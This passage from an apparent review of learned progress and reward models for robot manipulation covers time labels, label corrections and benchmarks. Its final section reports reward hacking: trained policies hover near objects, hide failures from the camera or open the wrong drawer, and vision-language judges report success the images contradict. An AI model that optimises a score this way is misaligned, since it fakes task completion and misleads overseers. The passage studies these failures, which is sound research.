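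This is evidence that real failures contain information that descriptions don't, but it supports the main claim less strongly. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so they may have shown the model what to look for in those tasks without making it a better judge in general. Tian and colleagues also didn't train a model on failures, and they didn't test Robometer, which had been trained on many.

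Tian and colleagues give mostly economic reasons for the shortage of failure data. A language model can cheaply produce thousands of bad answers in parallel, but a robot fails in real time and may break something. Most public datasets exist for training policies to copy experts, so their creators filter failures out. Companies with many robots keep most of theirs private. The researchers want laboratories to stop discarding the failures that occur anyway during testing and debugging.

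They also answer several objections. People judged the same attempts correctly without touch or force data, which suggests that the lack of such data doesn't explain the reward models' mistakes. A model could output an estimate of its uncertainty, but its rate of false positives is hard to calibrate without any negative examples. Formal rules for success would need less data, but researchers have struggled to write them for open-ended tasks.

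Simulators can supply failures without breaking anything, and they supplied most of Robometer's. Tian and colleagues support adding simulated failures to real data. They give priority to tasks with contact and soft materials, where real failures are hardest to collect, but simulators have trouble reproducing complex physical behaviour.

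## Tasks where progress goes backwards, stalls or repeats

A time-derived label rises by the same amount at every frame, whatever happens on the table. Real tasks depart from this steady rise in four ways:

- *Lost progress.* A robot smooths a piece of cloth, then loses its grip, and the wrinkles come back. The label keeps rising while the cloth gets further from being folded.
- *Pauses.* A gripper rests on a drawer handle for several seconds. The label rises although nothing changes.
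- *Steps that undo earlier ones.* To put a spoon away, somebody opens a drawer and later closes it. The label is right to rise, but the drawer ends up as it began.
- *Repeated states.* A robot that has to move three identical cups makes almost the same movement three times. The labels differ, but the images hardly do.

A setback and a necessary step can look the same. Closing a drawer is a setback if the task is to open it, but progress if the task is to put a spoon inside. Penalising all backward movement therefore discourages real setbacks but also some necessary steps. TimeRewarder, which learns from pairs of frames in both orders, has this difficulty. Suppose a 101-frame video starts and ends with the drawer closed, the drawer is half open at frames 21 and 81, and the camera can't see the spoon. The gaps from a closed drawer to a half-open one are 20, 80, −80 and −20 frames, which add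 up to zero, so the model would learn to give no reward for opening or closing the drawer. Puzzle games that force the player to backtrack raise the same problem.

Pauses aren't always faults either. A robot working a plug into a socket may seem to make no progress for a second or two. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) describes FARE, a method that rescues a stuck robot only when the lack of progress persists. FARE looks for a run of steps without progress and for a long period in which the score never exceeds its previous best. The second check catches a robot that keeps moving back and forth without making overall progress. FARE also avoids interrupting the robot while its gripper is closing on an object.

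### One image at two points in a task

Repeated states make progress ambiguous even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. *TimeRewarder* (Liu et al.) gives the example of a drawer task in which the hand looks the same when it reaches out, 4 steps before the goal, as when it draws back, 1 step before the goal. A model that sees only a single frame therefore predicts the average, 2.5 steps, both times.

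The last column of this table uses the fall in predicted steps as the reward:

| Moment | Image | True steps left | Predicted steps left | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | 5 | 5 | |
| Hand reaches out | B | 4 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Work at the drawer | C | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Work at the drawer | D | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Hand draws back | B | 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Goal | E | 0 | 0 | +2.5 |

With correct predictions, every step would earn +1. The actual rewards also add up to 5, so a policy that optimizes reward over enough steps is still rewarded for finishing. But the arm gets a large reward for reaching out and a penalty for the next step, so a policy that optimizes over only a few steps may stop with the hand at the drawer. Comparing two frames doesn't remove the ambiguity, because image C comes one step after the first B and two steps before the second.

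Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of recent frames. In this example, one extra frame is enough, because A followed by B means four steps are left, while D followed by B means one is left. They didn't test this version, and they list frequent back-and-forth motion as a current limitation in their conclusion.

### How much history helps

A window of recent video only helps if it includes something that distinguishes one repetition from another. If a robot has to wipe a table three times, ten seconds of video may look the same during the first wipe and the third. HIDE, a robot benchmark from *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (2026), includes tasks in which the robot has to count repetitions because the scene doesn't show how many it has completed. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues recommend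 a compact memory of which subgoals are complete, pending or no longer valid. If the memory only recorded completed subgoals, it would still list a cup as placed on the shelf after the cup had fallen off.

Tests of PRIMO R1, which Liu and colleagues present in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, give some idea of how much history helps. The 7-billion-parameter vision-language model writes out its reasoning before estimating what percentage of a task is complete. The researchers varied its input and measured its average error on one collection of real-robot recordings and two collections of simulated recordings.

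| Input | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Current image | 59.5 |
| First and current images | 46.5 |
| Video so far | 36.6 |
| Video and first image | 34.3 |
| Video and current image | 31.0 |
| Video, first image and current image | 31.4 |

The drop from 59.5 to 36.6 overstates the value of history. A model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 50 points, so the single-image version's error of 59.5 must have some cause besides missing information. A fairer comparison starts with the first and current images and adds the video between them, which lowers the error from 46.5 to 31.4. Some of that improvement may come from elapsed time, since the researchers used timestamps to divide the recordings into stages of progress. All the versions in the table have much larger errors than the finished system, which averages about 14 points on the same three sources.

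### Correcting time labels with other recordings

UR-VC, which Zhao and colleagues released in July 2026, corrects the labels before any model learns from them. For advantage labels like those of π\*0.6, t/T can't distinguish good actions from bad ones within a video, because it rises by H/T over any H frames. With H = 50 and T = 1,000, smoothing the cloth and letting it slip both get 0.05. Between videos, the advantage depends only on length, so ranking actions by it would pick out the fastest demonstrations.

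The correction relies on similar states turning up in other recordings at other times:

1. A pretrained image network, SigLIP-2, turns every frame into an embedding.
2. For each frame, a program searches every other video for the most similar frame, considering only frames whose time labels are within 0.3 of the original frame's label.
3. It discards matches with a cosine similarity below 0.90.
4. The average time label of the remaining matches, at most one per video, becomes the new label. A frame without matches keeps its old one.

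Suppose a grip slips 60% of the way through a video, and the wrinkled cloth resembles frames at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 in three other videos. The new label is 0.45. If the smooth cloth just before the slip had a corrected label of 0.58, the slip now has an advantage of −0.13.

The limit of 0.3 in step 2 prevents UR-VC from fully correcting large losses of progress. If the cloth comes completely undone at 0.9 and looks as it usually does at 0.2, its label still can't fall below 0.6. But the limit also preserves the different labels of repeated states. The two identical drawer images have time labels of 0.2 and 0.8, so UR-VC would never average them. UR-VC can't distinguish a large loss from a state that is supposed to recur, and it treats both as recurrences. Averaging also doesn't remove any delay that all the demonstrators share.

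On 150 recordings of a two-armed robot flattening and folding clothes, 98% of frames had a match in another video. With the new labels, 13.4% of frames had a clearly negative advantage, meaning that labelled progress fell by more than 0.02 over the next 5% of the recording, or about 1.7 seconds. The labels still correlated with time at 0.98. In one example, the label fell when a slipping grasp brought wrinkles back. Nobody measured true progress, so we don't know how many of the negative frames show real losses. Some may be noise, because the corrected curves became about a third smoother as the number of videos grew from 50 to around 10,000.

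The researchers then trained a robot policy on 5,700 ordinary demonstrations and 1,795 that included recovery from a bad state. They labeled the 20% of frames with the highest corrected advantage as positive. The resulting policy succeeded in 142 of 180 trials (78.9%), while a policy trained without advantage labels succeeded in 131 (72.8%). This difference could be due to chance, since two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time (z ≈ 1.35). Eight of the 11 extra successes came from trials on one light-yellow tablecloth.

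The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the correction. The baseline had no advantage labels, so an improvement could come from using labels rather than from correcting them. A baseline with labels from raw t/T would have been more informative.

### Stages of folding a T-shirt

Chen and colleagues developed SARM to deal with T-shirts that take very different amounts of time to flatten. Annotators mark where each stage begins and ends in every recording. A program then averages the share of time each stage takes across all recordings. In one set of recordings, the shares are 5% for grabbing the shirt, 5% for moving it to the centre, 25% for flattening it, 55% for folding it and 10% for putting it in the corner.

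The label for a frame in stage k is

y = (total share of the earlier stages) + (share of stage k) × (fraction of stage k's time that has passed)

A flattened shirt always gets a label of 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.35, whether flattening took 5 seconds or 80. Halfway through flattening, the label is 0.225. Stages also help when one step undoes an earlier one, since opening a drawer and closing it can be separate stages with separate labels.

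Within a stage, the label still rises steadily with time, so it doesn't record a slip during flattening. Chen and colleagues also excluded recordings with serious mistakes. They used ReWiND's method of training on rewound videos so that SARM would learn to predict falling scores. The model's input is the first frame and eight recent ones, taken a second apart. It predicts the stage first, then the progress within it.

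The researchers tested SARM on 36 real robot attempts, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly and ReWiND 27. When trained without rewound videos, SARM classified only 30 correctly, although its error on human demonstrations was no worse. In one failed attempt, the robot almost finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner anyway. ReWiND gave this ending a high score, while SARM's score reflected the failure.

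Chen and colleagues then used SARM to score 200 hours of demonstrations and trained a policy to copy the actions that raised the score most. Each figure in the table is the number of successes in 12 trials.

| Training data | From a flattened shirt | From a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, weighted equally | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations shorter than two minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND's scores | 6 | 3 |
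| All, weighted by SARM's scores | 10 | 8 |

In UR-VC's experiment, raw time labels would have roughly the same effect as choosing the fastest demonstrations. Choosing the fastest ones helped a lot with folding but not at all with a crumpled shirt, which takes time to flatten carefully.

### Comparing moments before and after a mistake

Stage boundaries don't indicate how much progress a robot loses when it drops a cup, and people would find it hard to put a number on the loss. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, avoid the number. They keep time labels for successful recordings in which nothing goes wrong. For the others, annotators mark events, and each event supplies a comparison:

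| Event | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|
| Stall | Progress stays about the same as before the stall |
| Loss followed by recovery | Progress is lower than both before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | Progress never exceeds its earlier level |
| Loss without recovery | Progress stays below its level before the loss |

The definitions depend on the state of the task rather than on movement. Waiting isn't automatically a stall if the task requires it, and a missed grasp counts as a loss only if the robot was already holding the object.

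For a loss followed by recovery, the penalty on a frame with score p is

[p − min(score before, score after) + m]², or 0 if the bracket is negative

where m is a small margin. Suppose the scores are 0.60 before a cup falls and 0.55 after the robot has picked it up again, and m is 0.10. Frames of the fallen cup then incur a penalty unless they score 0.45 or less. The annotator only has to say which moments to compare.

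Nie and colleagues tested each part of their method on four simulated tasks. The success rate, averaged over the whole of policy training, was 36.7% with time labels and event comparisons, and 19.6% with time labels alone. Adding comparisons between whole attempts to the time labels, similar to Robometer's, gave 19.4%. A model that continued training on event comparisons alone satisfied the most comparisons on new failures, 59%, but its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, too little to guide a policy, so time labels are still needed to set the scale of the scores. The combined model satisfied 54%, against 42% for time labels alone, so it still missed many losses of progress.

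Across 40 simulated tasks, policies trained with Event2Reward's potential-based shaping succeeded 63% of the time on average, compared with 48% for Robometer and 44% for a reward for success alone. On real robots, after half an hour of training, the three methods averaged 60%, 38% and 23%, respectively, on three tasks that required precise insertion, and 90%, 82% and 67% on three easier tasks.

### Keeping credit for finished subtasks

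Grana goes further and specifies how much progress a mistake costs. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, give the model a written list of K subtasks. The model picks out the unfinished one and estimates how complete it is. With k subtasks finished and a fraction p of the current one complete, the score is

(k + p) / K

In one recording of a robot assembling a model airplane, six of nine subtasks are complete when the robot starts to insert a screw. After 8.3 seconds it drops the screw. It spends the next 19 seconds on other movements, such as carrying the drill to the empty hole, and then tries again and succeeds. The progress label rises from 6/9 = 0.67 to 0.76, falls back to 0.67 at the drop and stays there until the new attempt, which raises it to 7/9 = 0.78. A label based on elapsed time would have risen throughout.

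To build these labels, annotators mark the end of each subtask and any stretches of poor or failed execution. Within an attempt, the label rises with time, but 20 times more slowly when, for example, the robot is holding the screw at the wrong angle.

The formula assumes that finished subtasks stay finished. It can credit a planned reversal, such as closing a drawer, if the list of subtasks includes it. But it can't credit the robot for removing a wing it mounted the wrong way round, even though that is necessary progress.

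To isolate the effect of the labels, Cao and colleagues trained Robometer on the same task recordings with its original labels and with theirs. With their labels, the score fell and later recovered at 85% of the marked failures in assembling a toy car, up from 49%, and at 70% for the airplane, up from 60%. Random scores can also do well on this measure, but the model became better at ranking good execution above poor execution too.

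On 50 new tasks, Grana's typical error (root mean square) was 0.180 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for the best alternative. The researchers measured these errors against curves they built using their own rules, so the figures reflect agreement with those rules as much as with the physical task.

The policy results are promising but small. A policy that copied actions weighted by Grana's scores succeeded in 7 of 12 trials on both the airplane and the car, compared with 5 of 12 without weights. In a second round, in which all the new training attempts were successful, the results were 9 with weights and 6 without for the airplane, and 8 with and 5 without for the car. When a robot assembling a toy tractor stopped making progress or skipped a step, a version of Grana switched on a slower planning system and chose among the predicted outcomes. The robot completed 9 of 10 tractors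 this way and 2 of 10 without planning.

### How much of the free label survives

All four methods still use time, but three of them need people to watch videos.

| Method | Added annotation | What still comes from time |
|---|---|---|
| UR-VC | None | Every label, after averaging |
| SARM | Stage boundaries in 700 recordings | The size of each stage and progress within it |
| Event2Reward | Events in about 72,600 recordings, plus a few for each new task | Labels for successes without mistakes |
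| Grana | Subtask boundaries and quality of execution | Progress within each attempt at a subtask |

SARM's annotations were enough for it to score 200 hours of demonstrations for policy training that needed no annotation themselves. Grana's annotators spent 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes when they gave progress scores directly. Marking only the subtask boundaries took 1.1 minutes, so judging the quality of execution added relatively little time. Grana also needed 15 to 100 annotated recordings for each of its long assembly tasks.

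Event2Reward required by far the most work. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, annotated the recordings, and people annotated them again without seeing the model's answers. In one large source, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event in 88% of recordings. Reviewers examined the 1,370 recordings with conflicting or incomplete annotations and agreed with the person in 1,079 and with the model in 230, so using the model alone would have been noticeably less accurate.

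Most of that work may be unnecessary for a single new task. On ten simulated tasks, skipping the training stage that used the large annotated collection lowered policy success only from 72% to 70%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. Both versions still learned from about 20 recordings of each task, including some with marked events. On the real robots, a person needed about one minute per task to mark the events in five imperfect attempts.

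## How progress models are tested

Most papers on progress models report VOC, the rank correlation between a model's scores and the order of frames in a successful video. This test is circular for models trained on time labels, because they are trained to predict a frame's position and VOC measures how well they predict the order of frames in other videos. If demonstrators usually fumble at the drawer handle for a few seconds, the training labels rise during the fumbling, and a model gets a higher VOC if its scores rise then too.

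A high VOC is informative for a model that sees one image at a time, because the model can't tell how much time has passed and has to recognise the stage of the task to put new frames in order. But many recent models receive the whole video so far, and they can get a high VOC just by raising the score as the video gets longer.

VOC can also penalize a model for correct predictions. If the demonstrator drops a cup halfway through, the predicted progress should fall, but VOC treats any fall as an error.

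### A clock and a model that reads the scene

Suppose a five-frame video shows a drawer opening by 5 cm per frame. Playing it forwards and then backwards gives nine frames with a single turning point. One "model" is a clock that ignores the images, and the other measures how far the drawer is open.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open (cm) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
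| Clock | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Scene model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

On the first five frames, the clock and the scene model both have a VOC of 1. Over all nine, the clock's correlation with time is still 1, while the scene model's is 0. Ordinary VOC would therefore rank the clock higher, even though the clock gives its highest score to a closed drawer.

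*Cycle-VOC* scores the forward and backward halves separately, then averages the two correlations. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise throughout the forward half or fall throughout the backward half. The clock gets 1 on the forward half and −1 on the backward half, for an average of 0, while the scene model gets 1 on both.

The test adds nothing for a model that scores single images, because the same images get the same scores in both directions. LIV, for example, has identical VOC and Cycle-VOC figures in the results below. The test is informative for models that use history, because their input still includes the forward half when the video reverses.

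### RoboValue

Cycle-VOC comes from RoboValue, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in late 2026. It covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 in the real world, with 2,792 test trajectories. Operators recorded all of them, including the failures, by remote control. In some, the robot makes a mistake and carries on, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails. In others, it repeats an action several times or completes the same subtasks in a different order. Annotators marked when each failure began and when the result of a correction became visible.

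Besides VOC and Cycle-VOC, the benchmark has three measures of progress over time and failure:

- *Memory-VOC* is VOC on videos in which similar images recur, such as a robot pressing a button five times.
- *Failure-point localisation* (FPL) finds the largest drop in the score and takes the peak before it as the model's estimate of when the failure began. The result is the error as a share of the video's length, so lower is better. If a failure begins 8 seconds into a 20-second video and the peak comes at 11 seconds, the error is 3/20, or 15%.
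- *Trajectory recovery reasoning* (TRR) checks whether the score moves in the right direction at each stage of a failure.

The last measure requires these directions:

| What the robot does | During the failure | Afterwards, without correction | During the correction | Once the outcome is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | Falls | Doesn't rise | | |
| Corrects the mistake | Falls | | Rises | Rises |
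| Tries and fails to correct it | Falls | | Rises | Falls |

A model passes a video only if it gets every stage right. A model whose score rose or fell at random would pass a quarter of the videos of the first kind and an eighth of each of the other kinds, or one sixth on average. The requirement that the score rise during a correction that later fails is debatable, because a model that detected the robot's bad grip early would fail the test.

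### Strong on progress, weak on failure

The benchmark combines its measures into four dimensions. *Task understanding* covers whether successes end with higher scores than failures and whether the score depends on the instruction. *Consistency* covers whether the score changes smoothly and whether a subtask earns similar credit when the subtasks are done in a different order. The table shows selected results for models that received no examples of the tasks.

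| Model | Overall | Progress over time | Failure and recovery | Task understanding | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 52.95 | 81.44 | 15.60 | 71.85 | 52.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.33 | 89.97 | 12.77 | 51.34 | 55.48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 41.94 | 69.15 | 4.75 | 57.80 | 46.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37.95 | 66.86 | −2.17 | 58.50 | 38.39 |
| Robometer-4B | 32.83 | 52.90 | 5.27 | 40.39 | 42.75 |
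| RynnValue-4B | 29.64 | 43.36 | −13.33 | 58.37 | 37.28 |
| TOPReward-32B | 20.00 | 34.46 | −10.83 | 25.32 | 43.78 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 are general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Flora is a robot reward model trained to grade partly completed tasks. TOPReward's score is the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether the task is complete.

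These figures aren't percentages of correct answers. For each measure, Liu and colleagues set 0 at roughly the result of random scores and 100 at a perfect result, and they keep negative values. GPT-6.1 Sol's 12.77 for failure and recovery is the average of two such figures:

1. Its error in locating failures averaged 29.9% of the video's length, over the standard setting and two changed ones. Random scores have an error of about 32%, so the result is 100 × (32 − 29.9)/32, or about 6.5.
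2. It passed 32.5% of the recovery tests, compared with 16.7% for random scores. The result is 100 × (32.5 − 16.7)/(100 − 16.7), or about 19.0.

Claude Opus 5.5 did better than chance on recovery but worse than chance at locating failures, where its error was 35.9%, and this brings its average below zero. Ten of the 17 models in this part of the benchmark have a negative average for failure and recovery.

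The score for progress over time weights VOC at 0.1, Memory-VOC at 0.4 and the backward half of Cycle-VOC at 0.5. A clock scores 100, 100 and −100 on these, so its total is zero. But on consistency, the same formulas would give it about 91, far above any real model, because its output rises perfectly smoothly.

### What the separate scores reveal

The next table gives the individual measures in the standard setting. All are multiplied by 100.

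| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | FPL (lower is better) | TRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 89.82 | 29.72 | 32.53 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 90.52 | 25.46 | 26.50 |
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | 90.72 | 36.99 | 15.98 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.25 | 88.52 | 52.15 | 34.84 | 28.24 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 2.36 | 29.76 | 24.83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.40 | 81.35 | 55.64 | 35.89 | 23.26 |
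| RoboReward-8B | 83.40 | 43.00 | 81.77 | 31.90 | 2.60 |
| LIV | 8.33 | 8.33 | 1.50 | 31.19 | 24.25 |
| Clock | 100 | 0 | 100 | 72.40 | 0 |
| Random scores | 0.21 | −0.38 | 1.54 | 32.18 | 16.83 |

TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC of 25 shows that its score tends to keep rising when the video runs backwards, although its VOC is about the same as Flora's. The problem varies widely by task. For hanging up mugs, TOPReward-32B had a VOC of 96 and a Cycle-VOC of 82, but for organising a table it had 93 and about 0. Averaged over tasks, its Cycle-VOC was 38 in simulation and 13 on real videos. RoboReward's Cycle-VOC is about half its VOC, which suggests that its score stays nearly flat when the video runs backwards.

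Memory-VOC has the same weakness as VOC. TOPReward-32B has the highest Memory-VOC of any model tested, probably for the same reason that the clock scores high. A high Memory-VOC is more informative when Cycle-VOC is also high, which is true only for GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora. Liu and colleagues point out that they prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to keep credit for finished work and withdraw it if the work was undone. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon received the same prompt and scored much lower, so the prompt can't fully explain GPT-6.1 Sol's scores.

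Robometer, by contrast, tracks reversals well but hardly distinguishes the first press of a button from the fifth. It receives only eight frames from the video so far, and these may miss some of the presses.

The recovery results show a tendency to score attempted corrections as successes even when they fail. The score GPT-6.1 Sol gave rose after 89% of successful corrections but fell after only 48% of failed ones. When the robot carried on without correcting its mistake, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 23% of the tests, slightly below the 25% expected from chance. RoboFAC, a model trained to answer questions about robot failures, passed 40% of these tests. It had the highest TRR of the models given no examples, 33.80, but its overall VOC was only 20.

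Locating a failure is hard partly because scores also drop when nothing has gone wrong. In one video, RoboFAC's score dropped close to the moment of failure, but it had already dropped by more during normal work. The test marked the earlier drop as the failure, giving an error of 45%.

The results depend little on the exact settings. Liu and colleagues varied sampling rates, time windows and similar choices for four of the models, and 252 of 262 pairwise rankings stayed the same.

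### Falls during a robot's own attempts

A video played backwards is an artificial setback. A cup being dropped, for example, looks different from reversed footage of a cup being picked up. Robometer was also trained on rewound videos, so a high Cycle-VOC may partly reflect that training.

The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark with natural failures. It contains 1,117 videos of robots carrying out 52 tasks with learned policies. Annotators marked when a robot completed or undid a step, and a program turned these events into a record of the task's true state. The main test checks whether the model's score moved in the same direction as the true state during each one-second interval in which that state changed.

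About nine in ten of these changes are rises, so a model that always predicts a rise is right about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore report results for falls separately. *Recall* is the share of real falls that the model detects. The *F1 score* combines recall with the share of predicted falls that are real.

| Model | VOC | Recall for falls | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0% | 0 |
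| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 23.7% | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24.4% | 0.366 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 26.3% | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4.4% | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 26.8% | 0.272 |

VOC here is a Pearson correlation. A model that predicted a fall every time would have an F1 of about 0.18, so Robometer's 0.214 is only slightly better. Robometer detected more than half of the cases where a robot completed a step and later undid it, but most falls in the benchmark are failed attempts or dropped objects. VLAC-Cut, trained on real failures and recoveries, has the lowest VOC in the table but a higher F1 than the other two robot models.

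Results also depend on how the model is queried. The general-purpose models in the table received the whole video in order. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared two images at a time, it detected 35.5% of the falls, but only a third of the falls it predicted were real, down from about three quarters.

In some videos, the robot lost progress or never finished the task. On most of these videos, scores from nearly two thirds of the 27 models and versions tested followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

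### Faithful, robust and useful

In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues divide evaluations into three groups. *Fidelity* tests check whether the score measures progress, *robustness* tests check whether it keeps its meaning when conditions change, and *usefulness* tests check whether it improves a robot's behavior.

Fidelity has several parts, because a score can put frames in the right order but give the wrong percentage complete, or rise smoothly for the wrong task. VOC tests only whether scores follow the order of frames over time, which Zhang and colleagues call chronological consistency. They also want tests of whether a model can detect when there is too little evidence for a score. None of the models in RRM-Bench-1K had an output for this. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still indicated progress.

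To check robustness, RoboValue repeats its tests with a different robot, and again with new lighting, backgrounds and clutter. GPT-6.1 Sol's VOC stayed above 97 in both cases, but its Memory-VOC fell from 90 to 78 with the other robot. The smaller version of TOPReward fell from a VOC of 82 to 64 in the new scenes.

Usefulness is a separate question because different uses require different things from a score. Choosing good attempts for training only requires a model to rank whole attempts. RoboReward-4B detected the fewest falls of any robot model in RRM-Bench-1K, but the 10% of attempts it ranked highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random 10%.

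Reinforcement learning can also succeed with an unfaithful score. If a model's estimates are always 0.3 too low and the reward is the change in score, the error cancels and the policy learns what it would from the correct score. With potential-based shaping, even a badly wrong score leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the task reward is right. Zhang and colleagues add that success depends on exploration, the policy's design and how people reset the scene. The ranker trained on robot arms produced a reward that worked for the game Catrap, even though its score was probably unfaithful there.

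A model's scores can also correlate almost perfectly with true progress and still produce many wrong rewards. Suppose opening the drawer takes 100 steps, so true progress rises by 0.01 per step, and the model's estimate for each frame has an independent random error with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Its scores would have a correlation above 0.99 with true progress. But the error in the difference between two frames would be about 0.042, four times the real change, so about 41% of the steps would get a reward with the wrong sign. Measuring the change over 20 steps would almost eliminate the wrong signs but would delay the reward. RoboValue's smoothness test is meant to detect this kind of problem, along with long flat stretches. GPT-6.1 Sol, with a VOC of 98.5, scored only 19 out of 100 on it.

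A score can also be too coarse or too slow. RoboReward gives one of five scores, which is suitable for grading a finished attempt, but on RRM-Bench-1K its score stayed the same through about three quarters of the changes in the task. Large vision-language models may need to process many frames before giving a score, which is acceptable for sorting recorded videos but makes it difficult to score every step while a robot is moving. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model to update the score frequently and calling a larger one only when the task reaches a new stage or the small model is uncertain.

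## Policies that raise the score without doing the task

If the reward formula is faulty, a policy can get more reward by hovering near the goal or looping than by finishing the task, even if the progress model's scores are perfect. If the model gives high scores to places outside the demonstrations, as in Rank2Reward's maze, the policy can learn to go there. The policy can also raise its score by doing something that only looks like the task on camera, such as opening the drawer above the one named in the instruction.

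Behaviour that only looks like the task is harder to guard against. A better formula still passes the model's mistake on to the policy, and a penalty for unfamiliar frames may not help, because an arm opening the upper drawer looks much like an arm opening the middle one. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, explains why such mistakes matter more in training than in sorting recorded videos. Errors average out when a score only selects among existing recordings, but training searches for whatever scores highest, so a single rare error can make the reward useless.

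### Rising reward without success

Tian and colleagues saw scores on recorded videos keep rising while a robot spilled nuts. This is a scoring error, but it takes a training run to find out whether a policy will learn to exploit it.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on a nut assembly task, using a vision-language model's yes-or-no judgement of whether the task was complete as the reward. Over five random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. Models of this kind often classified the task as complete as soon as the arm picked up the object. This reward uses no time labels, so the problem isn't specific to learning from frame order.

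Their remedy uses 3 to 10 demonstrations to improve the instruction that the model receives. A program cuts each demonstration off at every frame, which produces many clips of an unfinished task. A second model then rewrites the instruction, and the program keeps a new version if it scores higher on

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

An instruction that makes the model always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the researchers repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. Policies trained with the rewritten instructions consistently did better than those trained with other rewards from vision-language models. But all the clips come from successful demonstrations, so none show an arm handling the wrong object.

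*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained partly on frame order. For real videos, the model learns from time labels and reversed stretches, much as ReWiND does. For simulated videos, its progress labels come from the distances between gripper, object and goal. Policies were trained from scratch on 40 tasks with the model's predictions as their only reward. They succeeded at least 50% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the reward.

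For each task, the researchers compared the highest progress that the reward model predicted during an attempt with the highest true reward. When GPT-5 or Google's Gemini models supplied the reward, most failed policies had high predicted progress but little true success. In 42% of the GPT-5 failures they reviewed, and 9% of the SOLE-R1 failures, the main error was predicting a success that the images contradicted. For example, a model might report that the gripper had lifted an object when the gripper was only blocking the camera's view. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a reward too flat or noisy to learn from.

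SOLE-R1's training data also included simulated attempts in which the robot moved randomly. Without them, the model learned only from expert videos and reversed segments of them, and reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to hover near objects, line up with them or hide a failure from the camera, so reversed video did not adequately replace real mistakes. The labels for simulated videos still came from distances, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of time labels.

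Progress rewards can also be almost as high for failure as for success. *RARM* (2026) reports that the reward for failure was 97% of the reward for success with GVL, 88% with Robometer, 84% with Robo-Dopamine and 82% with VIP. With its own method, which takes the model's confidence into account, the figure was 50%.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Reward hacking is easy to notice if the robot never succeeds. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which success and one kind of failure increased together.

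In the main task, a simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure*. A program classifies every attempt from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which is not an input to the reward models.

The arm's diffusion policy starts with random numbers and turns them into a short sequence of movements by removing noise in several steps. The initial policy had learned from demonstrations alone. The researchers then trained it further with PPO, using a different reward in each group of runs. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts.

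The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's own training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
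| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, while none of the five runs with the true reward increased them by more than 4.1. Three more runs with each reward gave similar results. The policies had moved about equally far from the initial policy, so stronger training with Robometer doesn't explain the difference.

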